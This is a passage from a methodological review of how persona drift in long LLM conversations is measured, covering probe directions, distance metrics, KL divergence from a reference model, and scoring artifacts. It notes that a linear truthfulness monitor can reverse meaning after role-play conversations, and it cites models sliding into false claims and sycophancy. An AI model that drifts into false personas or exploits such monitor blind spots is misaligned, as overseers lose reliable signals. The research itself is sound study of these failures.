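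Steering doesn't establish that a trait's natural changes appear along the same direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that directions that work well for reading a concept don't necessarily work well for steering it, and recommends checking each use separately. To validate a drift score, researchers would need to collect ratings of the trait at many turns and compare them with the projections within each conversation. A high correlation across different instructions is not enough, because the projection could separate a model told to flatter from one told to criticise but miss a gradual increase in flattery.

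### When a direction changes its meaning

Researchers usually fit a persona direction on single questions and then apply it to long conversations. This assumes that the direction represents the same thing at turn 30 as it did with no history. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for factuality, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

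They wrote yes/no questions and gave the model each question with both answers already filled in. They recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" and fitted a classifier that separated factual answers from false ones. Its score φ measures how far an answer lies towards the factual side. They then calculated

margin = sum over questions of [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)].

A positive margin means that the direction still separates the answers the right way round, and a negative one means that it has reversed.

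After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two deliberately false answers, the direction scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It might have captured only which answer the model was expected to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier had to find a direction that separated true from false answers under both conditions.

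They then replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

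The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras and from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed the reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

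If a researcher studying drift used this direction to monitor truthfulness, a model's false claims about chakras would score as more factual than true ones. The monitor would miss the drift or even report an improvement. General test questions would not reveal the problem, because their true answers still scored as more factual than their false ones.

Researchers who use fixed directions can reasonably reply that the direction always represented something like "true according to the current speaker", and that only the label "factual" was wrong. For a measure of persona drift, changing with the speaker is the intended behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues themselves suggest that the activations follow the role the model is playing. When they gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction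 stories on similar subjects had much less effect, perhaps because they did not give the model a role.

The experiment also concerned factuality at a single answer token, in a small number of conversations. A persona direction averaged over a whole reply might be more stable, but the role-play explanation does not guarantee this, and each direction would need to be tested.

Steering results are mixed as well. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which steering made the model more likely to answer yes when there was no conversation history. The same steering made it more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation, but had roughly its original effect after the consciousness conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) chose steering settings at the first turn and kept them for 20 turns in Qwen3-8B. The share of replies that were fluent and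 expressed the intended concept fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, from 91% to 71% with an ordinary written instruction, and from 52% to 37% with the best competing steering method. Fixed interventions can therefore last, but the follow-up messages in this test were neutral and did not push the model into another role.

Researchers can check a persona direction at turn 30 without waiting for drift. They can take the transcript up to that point, add prepared replies with and without the trait, each to a separate copy, and see whether the projection separates them as well as it did at turn 1. Some of the replies should concern the topic of the conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal there.

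### Is straight-line distance right?

Researchers can compare activations along a single direction or measure the distance between whole vectors, usually in a straight line. If personas lie on a curved surface, the straight-line distance can understate how far apart they are along that surface, much as two towns on opposite sides of a bay are close on the map but far apart by road.

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) compared seven distance measures using about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each persona answered 40 questions. To compute its vector, they took the activations at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activations for the same question without a persona, and averaged the results.

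To find out which distance best matched behaviour, they gave the personas 150 further questions about situations, some multiple-choice and some open, and then formed triplets of an anchor persona, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. A distance is correct on a triplet if it places the similar persona closer to the anchor than the different one, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

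| Distance | How it works | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Cosine | Based on the angle between vectors | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Mahalanobis | Straight line, with more weight on directions in which personas rarely differ | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| UMAP | Distance after a compression that keeps neighbours together | 64.2% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
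| Diffusion map | How easily a random walk between neighbours connects two personas | 65.0% | 64.5% | 63.7% |
| Isomap | Shortest path through a network of neighbouring personas | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Geodesic | Shortest path through the network, with more weight on rare directions | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The geodesic distance did best in every model, beating the straight-line distance by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Two thirds of the behavioural measure came from embeddings of the open answers, and these embeddings have the weaknesses described earlier. But the advantage was nearly the same on the multiple-choice answers alone, so the embeddings can't explain it.

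None of the distances predicted behaviour very well. Even the best one got about a third of the triplets wrong, although the triplets were selected so that the different persona was at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the similar one. Curvature mattered much more for some pairs than others. The improvement was 11 to 12 points in the quarter of pairs where the path through the network was longest relative to the straight line, and at most 1.5 points in the quarter where it was shortest.

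Xu and colleagues represented each persona by a single average and did not follow any conversation from turn to turn. Their results give a reason to distrust straight-line distance as a measure of drift between very different personas, but do not show that conversations move along the curved surface. The geodesic distance also depends on which personas are in the network. To apply it to a conversation, researchers would have to connect each reply to nearby personas, and a reply unlike any of them would have no reliable position.

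### A behavioural measure beside a geometric one

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether activations agree with a measure based only on behaviour. It studies hallucination, refusal and sycophancy using six datasets and three open models, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination. It orders the questions so that consecutive ones are on similar topics.

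For the behavioural measure, a program labelled each reply according to whether the behaviour was present. The researchers treated the labels as a two-state Markov chain and added the probability of staying in "present" to the probability of staying in "absent". If the previous reply made no difference, the sum would be 1. For one refusal dataset it was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57, averaged over the models. The probability of a refusal was 90% after another refusal and 33% after a helpful answer.

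The difference of 0.57 measures how much the chance of a refusal depends on the previous turn. In a two-state chain, this effect shrinks by the same factor every turn, so after five turns an early refusal would change the chance of another by only 0.57⁵, or about 0.06. The real conversations depended on their earlier turns for slightly longer than such a chain would. Replies two and three turns back also improved predictions, so the label alone is not a state.

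The geometric measure was the angle between the average activations for replies with the behaviour and the average for replies without it. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the behavioural sum had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a large angle is a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to leave its current behaviour.

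Their further experiments weaken this conclusion. When they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the angles stayed about the same but most of the persistence disappeared. So the angle measures how distinct two kinds of reply are in the activations, but a model can still switch easily between very distinct kinds.

Similar neighbouring questions also create persistence without any influence from history. If two harmful requests come one after the other, a model may refuse both for the same reason. To separate these explanations, a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B held the question fixed and varied whether the previous reply had shown the behaviour. The reported probabilities sum to 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal datasets, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The sums were 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy and 1.03 for both hallucination datasets. The smaller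 experiment used one model and only questions that it had answered both ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the original persistence of refusal came from similar questions.

Simhi and colleagues report a second sign of a trap. When the behaviour changed from one turn to the next, the activations rotated on average by only 77% of the angle between the mean activations for the two behaviours, as if part of the old behaviour remained. But a reply at the moment of a switch may be a borderline case, and its activations could lie between the two means regardless of the earlier turns.

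The two measures therefore identify the same behaviours as most persistent when the topic is steady, but different ones when it is not. Measuring only the angle would have shown no difference between the steady and shuffled conversations.

### Access, comparison and choice of layer

Recording activations requires access to the model's weights, which developers of the most capable models do not publish. Lu and colleagues used open models without reasoning training. Simhi and colleagues could apply only their behavioural measure to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found sums between 0.99 and 1.40. They call this an initial indication of geometric traps in closed models, but the shuffled conversations show that angles and persistence do not always correspond. Replaying a closed model's transcript through an open model measures only how the open model represents the text.

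Raw projections from different models are not comparable, because each model has its own activation space and typical vector length. One remedy is to put every model on a common scale, for instance with 0 at the average role and 1 at the default Assistant. Another is to translate directions between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* did this with maps fitted on neutral text. The translated directions kept most of their ability to detect a concept but kept less of their steering effect. The test covered three models and three concepts, and it did not track any of them over a conversation.

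Studies also take their readings from different places.

| Study | Tokens | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Average over the reply | Middle |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Average over the reply | 20 of 28 |
| Xu and colleagues | Last token of the reply | 14 or 16, depending on the model |
| Simhi and colleagues | First token of the answer | 85% of the way through |
| Lampinen and colleagues | "Yes" or "No" | Chosen by the classifier's accuracy |
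| *Neural Transparency* | Last token of the instructions | Chosen by fit to the instructed trait level |

The choice of layer can matter almost as much as the choice of distance. In Llama, Xu and colleagues' geodesic distance was correct on 63.1% of triplets in early layers, 68.2% in middle layers and 65.8% in late layers. Simhi and colleagues found a correlation above 0.60 between their two measures at all four depths they tried, with the highest at 85% depth. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal at every layer where they could read factuality reliably. Researchers who try many layers and report only the one with the clearest drift will tend to overstate the drift, so they should choose the layer on separate data before scoring the conversations.

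## Distance from a reference model and the claim of a restoring force

Another way to measure drift is to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model that has read the same conversation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the distance from its reference model, GPT-4.1, settles at a stable level, as though a restoring force pulled it back, and that reminding the tested model of its goal lowers that level. The paper uses these results to argue against the common view that drift keeps growing as conversations get longer.

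### A distance between probabilities

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model under test gives each possible next token y the probability q(y), and the reference model gives it p(y), then

D = Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two words can come next, "yes" and "no". The test model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5. With natural logarithms,

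D = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

D is zero only when both models give every word the same probability, and it has no upper limit. If the reference model gave "yes" a probability of one in a thousand, D would be 5.9, and at one in a million it would be 12.1. A few tokens with near-zero probability under the reference model can therefore account for most of a reply's divergence.

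This makes some practical details important, and Dongre and colleagues leave out several of them. The formula requires both models to assign probabilities to the same list of tokens, but GPT-4.1, Llama and Qwen divide text into tokens differently. If the reference probability for a token is missing or zero, the software has to substitute a small number, which affects D and caps it. If the smallest allowed probability is one in a million, D for a single token can't exceed 13.8. Dongre and colleagues also don't specify whether D is a sum or an average over the tokens of a reply. If it is a sum, longer replies will tend to have a higher D.

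### What one distance leaves out

In the two-word example, suppose the test model changes from 90% "yes" to 90% "no" while the reference model stays at 50%. D is 0.368 before and after the change. With three or more words, the test model's probabilities can keep changing while D stays constant. A flat curve of D therefore doesn't show that the model has settled, and neither does a plateau in embedding distance. D is also not a state, because a conversation heading for "yes" and one heading for "no" can have the same value.

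The reference model can drift too, because GPT-4.1 receives the original goal and the whole conversation so far, including the test model's mistakes. If the conversation leads both models away from the goal in the same way, D stays low. A model that writes differently from GPT-4.1 has a high D from the first turn, before anything has drifted. Drift in this measure is therefore the change in D, because the level of D mostly reflects how different the two models are.

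Dongre and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They chose GPT-4.1 as the reference because it follows instructions well. They treat it as a fixed point of comparison rather than as the correct answer, and note that another reference could give different results.

### The recurrence

They describe the change in D from one turn to the next as

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic change at a given level of divergence, η is random noise of magnitude at most ε, and δ is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder. The equilibrium D* is the level of divergence at which the expected change is zero.

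The paper states that D approaches D* if g is monotone, meaning that it only rises or only falls as D grows. That isn't enough, because a g that rises with D would push the divergence away from D*. The proof sketch adds the missing assumption, which is that the gap to D* shrinks on average by a factor λ below 1 at every turn. It then gives the bound

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

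where δ̄ is the average strength of the interventions. The assumption about λ is the restoring force itself, so the bound describes what such a force would do and can't be evidence that one exists.

The bound also fails for strong interventions. When δ̄ is larger than ε, the last term is negative, and after enough turns the formula requires a negative distance. Dongre and colleagues' intended conclusion does follow directly from the recurrence. If the gap shrinks by a factor λ each turn, a constant intervention δ lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.5 and δ = 1, it falls by 2.

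### The rewriting task and τ-bench

In the first experiment, a model rewrites a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user also makes increasingly strong requests that conflict with these rules, such as "Add a personal anecdote". In the reminder condition, the researchers restate the rules at turns 3 and 6. In an illustration with a 130-word limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B writes 118 words, then 170, then 160, and then 125 after a reminder.

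Dongre and colleagues plot D at each turn and its running average, which flattens out at about 17.5 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 15.0 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. They present the flattening as convergence to an equilibrium. But a running average flattens even when the series behind it doesn't settle, because each new value counts for less. If D alternated between 10 and 20 forever, its running average would begin 10, 15, 13.3, 15, 14, 15, 14.3, 15. The turn-by-turn values are better evidence, and Dongre and colleagues report that these fluctuated without growing exponentially.

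These values depend on the user's script as well as on the models. All the models changed their behaviour at turn 8, when the requests became incompatible with the rules. The input u(t) is different at every turn, so the experiment doesn't show how D would change without the script's influence.

The second experiment uses τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The model under test plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and a profile with rules. It talks to an agent that can look up and change orders. In one example, the customer gives a date of birth even though the profile forbids it. At each turn, the researchers compare the customer's reply with the one GPT-4.1 would have given in the same role.

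Without reminders, the average KL divergence on τ-bench was 5.8 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 6.8 for Qwen2-7B and 6.9 for LLaMA-3.1-70B. The larger Llama was further from GPT-4.1 than the smaller one, though it was closer in the rewriting task. Dongre and colleagues report that D stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns and sometimes fell slightly.

### Three measures of the same reminders

On τ-bench, the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. They also measured semantic similarity and had a judge model, o1, score from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's profile, the goal and the conversation. The table shows how the averages over all turns changed with these reminders.

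| Model | KL divergence | Semantic similarity | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5.83 to 5.39 (−7.5%) | 0.573 to 0.556 (−3.0%) | 2.84 to 3.30 (+16.4%) |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 to 6.38 (−6.5%) | 0.538 to 0.532 (−1.1%) | 2.86 to 3.38 (+18.2%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 6.88 to 6.07 (−11.8%) | 0.506 to 0.516 (+2.0%) | 2.69 to 3.42 (+27.4%) |

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the reminders reduced KL divergence from GPT-4.1 but also reduced semantic similarity to it, while the judge's scores clearly improved. Qwen shows the same pattern. The changes in similarity are small and the published averages have no error bars, so these changes may be noise. Even if they are, a researcher who measured only similarity would have concluded that reminders do nothing.

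The judge's scores are the strongest evidence that the reminders helped, but they depend on the reference model, because the judge's instructions include GPT-4.1's reply as the "ideal reference" for comparison. A reminder could also lower D without improving behaviour much if both models repeat its wording and so become easier to predict.

The paper contains a second set of results that doesn't match the first. In the second set, LLaMA-3.1-8B has a KL divergence of 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, and "Qwen 2.5 VL 7B" is listed in place of Qwen2-7B. The text's claims of a reduction of up to 30% and a perfect judge score of 5.0 fit the second set, not the first. Dongre and colleagues don't explain the difference in scale.

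### Regressing change on level

The case for a restoring force rests on a regression. For each model, the researchers fit a straight line to the change in divergence as a function of its current level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise.

They interpret a negative slope b as a restoring force, since high values then tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The line crosses zero at −a/b, which they take as the equilibrium.

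A fair die passes this test. After a six, the next roll is lower by 2.5 on average, and after a one it is higher by 2.5. The expected change after rolling D is 3.5 − D, so the slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5. Nothing pulls the die back towards 3.5, because each roll is independent of the last.

The same holds for any independent noise around a fixed mean. Write D(t) = μ + e(t), where the e(t) are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The change is e(t+1) − e(t), and only the second term is related to D(t). So

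- the slope is the covariance of the change with D(t), divided by the variance of D(t), or −σ²/σ² = −1
- the intercept a is μ, because the average change is zero, so the equilibrium −a/b is also μ
- R², the share of variance the line explains, is (σ²)² / (σ² × 2σ²) = 0.5.

Independent, normally distributed noise would produce a rank correlation of about −0.69 between level and change. That is almost the same as the correlations below −0.7 that Dongre and colleagues cite as further support for a restoring force.

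To see what the slope measures, it helps to rewrite the regression as

D(t+1) = a + (1 + b) D(t) + noise.

If the slope is b, the carry-over, or the share of a deviation that remains one turn later, is 1 + b. At a slope of −0.3, 70% remains, so the divergence returns gradually, as the phrase "restoring force" suggests. At −1, nothing remains, and the current divergence doesn't help to predict the next one. This could be described as an infinitely fast return, but the numbers would be the same if the conversation had never been displaced. Distinguishing the two cases would require disturbing the conversation itself.

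### The published fits

Dongre and colleagues don't compare their results with independent noise. The first row of the table below adds that comparison, and the carry-over column follows from their slopes.

| Model and condition | Slope b | Carry-over 1 + b | R² | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | the mean |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.043 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
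| LLaMA-3.1-70B | −1.049 | −0.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B with reminders | −1.007 | −0.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.432 | −0.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders | −2.444 | −1.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of those have an R² of 0.494. None of the six shows the gradual return that a carry-over well above zero would indicate.

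The GPT-4.1 rows compare the reference model with itself, so the divergence should be zero if both copies read the same text. The paper reports a divergence below 0.05 in one place and about 0.7 in another, while the fit gives an equilibrium of 1.8 with residuals as large as 5.8. Dongre and colleagues don't explain these differences. Unless the two copies received different text, GPT-4.1 can't have drifted away from itself, yet its slope is about as negative as that of LLaMA-3.1-70B. The regression therefore finds a "restoring force" even though there was probably no drift to reverse.

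The slope of −2.444, the steepest in the table, has a different problem. Taken literally, it describes an unstable oscillation with no attractor. A shock dies away only if the carry-over is between −1 and 1, according to Reed College's notes on time series. Here the carry-over is −1.444, so each deviation changes sign and grows by 44% per turn. A conversation that started 1 unit above the equilibrium would be 1.4 below it after one turn, 2.1 above it after two, and 27 below it after nine. The last of these would make D negative, and a KL divergence can't be negative.

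The conversations almost certainly did not behave like this, and the reminders may have steepened the slope. When a reminder lowers D for one turn, D falls from a high value and then rises from a low one, and both changes make the slope more negative. The regression has no separate term for the turns with reminders.

The equilibria also don't support the claim that reminders consistently lower them. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the equilibrium rises from 14.8 to 15.7, though this isn't good evidence that reminders do harm, since the typical residual in these two fits is 4 to 5 units. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the equilibrium falls by 2.8, but that is relative to the unstable fit.

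### Error pushes the slope towards −1

A slope near −1 doesn't show that the underlying process has no memory, because measurement error can hide that memory. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, distinguish dynamic error, which carries over into later values, from measurement error, which affects only one. In a conversation, an unusual user request that raises D for a single turn would count as measurement error in this sense, even if the software computed D perfectly.

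If φ is the true carry-over and λ now stands for the share of the total variance that is measurement error, the regression estimates (1 − λ)φ. If the true carry-over is 0.9 and half the variance is error, the estimate is 0.45 and the slope is −0.55 instead of −0.10. As the share of error approaches 1, the slope approaches −1 whatever the true process is.

Schuurman and colleagues illustrated this with daily mood ratings that eight women recorded for about three months. In their model, between 34% and 50% of the variance was error. For one woman, the estimated carry-over was 0.21 when they ignored the error and 0.69 when they allowed for it, so her mood seemed to lose 79% of a deviation overnight in the first analysis and 31% in the second. The second estimate was very imprecise, even with around 90 daily ratings.

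### Eight turns are very few

Short series bias the slope in the same direction. For example, a random walk that moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal chances, has no restoring force, so its true slope is 0. Three recorded values, the fewest that allow a fit, give two changes, so the fitted line passes through both points exactly. Its slope is 0 if both steps go the same way and −2 if they go opposite ways, which averages to −1.

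Marriott and Pope described this kind of bias in 1954, and it gets smaller as series get longer. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give the approximate bias of one standard estimator as −(1 + 4φ)/T, where φ is the true carry-over and T is the number of values in the series. They also cite a simulation with six values and a true carry-over of 0.90, where the estimates were too low by 0.73 on average, so a true slope of −0.10 would be estimated as −0.83.

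Dongre and colleagues used least squares, which is usually less biased than that estimator. But Krone and colleagues found that every method performed poorly with 10 values. At that length, up to 15% of the least-squares estimates fell outside the range from −1 to 1, although the true carry-over in every simulated series was inside that range. Such estimation error is a more likely explanation of the −1.444 than a real oscillation. Krone and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 50 values.

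The published fits seem to have used far fewer. All six rank correlations in the paper are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven pairs of values. Each fit therefore appears to use the seven changes in a single eight-turn series, possibly an average over several conversations. The levels of D match the rewriting task rather than τ-bench, so the regression probably provides no evidence about the customer simulations.

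Economists have a standard test for a random walk in such a regression. Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, extended their earlier work to a joint test of whether the intercept is 0 and the carry-over is 1. Because a random walk tends to produce negative slopes, the usual significance thresholds are too lenient, and Dickey and Fuller calculated new ones. A test of the slope alone rejects a random walk only if the slope is at least about 3 standard errors below zero in a series of 25 values, and further below in a shorter one.

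If each fit uses seven pairs, the R² values imply slopes between 1.4 and 3.6 standard errors below zero, and only the slope for LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders is more than 3 below. In the other five cases, the regression can't rule out a random walk, and in most of them it can't rule out independent noise either. Over a long conversation, the divergence would stay around the same level under independent noise, but in a random walk it would eventually wander far from where it started.

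More conversations would help, and a laboratory can run hundreds of them cheaply. Schuurman and Hamaker's *Measurement error and person-specific reliability in multilevel autoregressive models* extends the model that includes measurement error to many people, so that having many series can partly make up for each one being short. Such a model could estimate the carry-over and the error separately for conversations. A carry-over reliably between 0 and 1 would be evidence of a gradual return.

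### Bounded over the turns observed

Dongre and colleagues checked the reliability of their slopes with a bootstrap, which repeats the fit many times on random selections of the conversations. The 95% intervals for b contained only negative values, which is reasonable evidence that the result didn't come from a few unusual conversations. But the bootstrap doesn't distinguish a restoring force from noise, because independent noise also gives a negative slope in nearly every selection, and the bias from short series affects all the selections alike.

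The paper calls its bound "illustrative rather than universal" and offers the recurrence as a way to interpret its observations, not as a proof. The useful result is therefore the observation that, over the 8 to 10 turns of these tasks, divergence from GPT-4.1 did not grow steadily, even when the user kept making requests that conflicted with the rules. This counts against the view that errors must compound at every turn, at least over such short conversations. A direct test would compare D in early and late turns across many longer conversations and report the uncertainty, without assuming an equilibrium.

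Later work has sometimes treated the stronger claim as established. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether a model's verdict on an item changes after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The bias hardly grew with the length of the history, which the paper presents as consistent with drift equilibria. But the researcher assembled each history in advance, so the experiment could show that a longer history adds little bias, but not that a biased model recovers.

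*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) associates context equilibria with a different measure, the straight-line distance between the embeddings of the current reply and the first one. *Drift No More?* measures distance from another model's probabilities at the same turn. A model can stay equally far from GPT-4.1 while moving steadily away from its own first reply, so a finding about one distance doesn't carry over to the other.

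*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues the opposite, that drift can slow but can't reverse unless someone clears the context, because the uncorrected text stays in the conversation and keeps influencing later replies. The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Drift measured by KL divergence did reverse on τ-bench, where D fell after most of the reminders. But a fall in D doesn't show that the old mistakes have lost their influence. A researcher could test this by comparing replies after a correction with replies in an otherwise identical conversation where the mistake never occurred.

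## How the metric changes the estimated drift rate

A drift rate is the change in a measure divided by the time the change took, so its units depend on the measure. Judge points per turn can't be converted into cosine distance per turn. Measures can even differ in direction, as the three measures of the τ-bench reminders did. Two researchers who measure the same underlying quantity can also report quite different rates if they record it on different scales.

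### Steady drift that looks like a switch

Suppose a hidden quantity z, such as how strongly a model leans towards a new persona, starts at −4 and rises by 0.5 every turn. The researcher can't observe z and records the score

s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which always lies between 0 and 1.

| Turn | z | Score | Rise in score over the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
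| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The hidden quantity moves at a constant speed, but the score rises about eleven times as fast at turn 8 as at turn 0. A researcher who saw only the scores would probably describe a stable persona, a sudden switch around turn 8, and then another stable persona. A classifier that changes its label at a score of 0.5 would show the entire drift happening in a single turn.

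The scale also affects how well an intervention seems to work. A reminder that lowers z by 1 takes the score from 0.50 to 0.27 at turn 8, but only from 0.98 to 0.95 at turn 16. Measured by the score, the reminder looks nearly eight times as effective at turn 8, although z falls by the same amount at both turns.

In this example, the researcher can recover z as log(s/(1 − s)), the log-odds of the score. At turn 4 this gives log(0.12/0.88), or about −2. The right scale depends on the purpose. If s is the probability of a harmful reply, s is what matters to the user, and the risk rises fastest around turn 8. Log-odds are more useful for deciding whether anything new happened at turn 8 to cause the rise.

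### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have debated the same problem with emergent abilities, which are abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. Some of these abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the metric.

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer has five tokens and the metric requires all of them to be right, accuracy is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

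Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the token edits needed to correct the same answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. They also deliberately produced a jump in a family of image-reconstruction networks through their choice of metric. The networks' average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

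All-or-nothing scoring can also distort estimates of drift in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has five formatting rules, and its chance of keeping each one falls by 2 percentage points per turn, from 100%. If the rules are independent, the share of fully compliant replies falls by almost 10 points in the first turn. After 10 turns the model keeps 80% of the rules, but only 33% of its replies are fully compliant. After 20 turns the figures are 60% and 8%, and after 30 they are 40% and 1%. The strict score drops steeply at first and then levels off, although the model keeps losing rules at the same rate.

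Small samples exaggerate these effects. If the score in the first table is the probability that a reply has drifted, a researcher with ten conversations has an 83% chance of finding no drifted replies at turn 0 and a 62% chance at turn 2. A researcher who finds none at either turn will miss the early rise. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-3. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the strict metric.

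They did not claim that every jump is an artifact, and later work found some jumps that a continuous metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps disappear, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic.

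The reply most directly relevant to conversations is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, successes and failures, which remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error score. As the models got larger, average accuracy rose fairly gradually, largely because more runs succeeded. Scores within a single series of models could still jump when the series moved from one cluster to the other.

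An average over conversations can hide jumps in the same way. An average score of 0.50 at turn 8 may mean that every conversation is halfway to the new persona, or that half of them have switched completely and the rest haven't moved. Converting the average to log-odds can't distinguish these cases, but a histogram of the individual scores can, as long as the score is continuous.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks instead for a jump at the same point in several continuous measures. Drift researchers could do the same but would need to rule out simple shared causes. For example, if replies suddenly double in length, several measures may jump together without any change of persona.

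### Personas and log-odds

The score in the first table was invented, but experiments on prompting have found a similar curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of exchanges in which the assistant took on a persona, such as a narcissistic one, and answered questions like "Is the following statement something you would say?" They asked a new question and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. As they increased the number of examples to 128, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. It typically changed fastest near 0.5.

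They explain the curve as the accumulation of evidence. Each example makes the persona more likely relative to the model's other ways of answering, and the contributions add up in log-odds. Steering the activations along a persona direction adds a further amount. Their equation is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting level. The constants a and γ give the effect of steering and of the examples, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not.

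The equation predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 averaged over five personas. This is good evidence that steering and examples combine roughly additively in log-odds, at least over the moderate steering strengths where the pattern held. It is weaker evidence for the exact curve over the number of examples, N, because the fit used the same values of N at other steering strengths.

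Bigelow and colleagues took their questions from existing persona datasets, and every example answer supported the persona. In an ordinary conversation, some replies would support the persona and others would count against it, and the model would be responding partly to its own earlier output. Their equation describes average behaviour, so a single conversation may not change smoothly. The equation still gives researchers a reason to plot log-odds alongside probabilities before calling a rapid change a transition between two states.

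### Movement that comes from noise

Rescaling can't correct for random error, which makes distances between turns too large. Let x(t) be the true position at turn t, for instance the average embedding of all the replies the model might give at that point. The researcher records one reply,

y(t) = x(t) + e(t),

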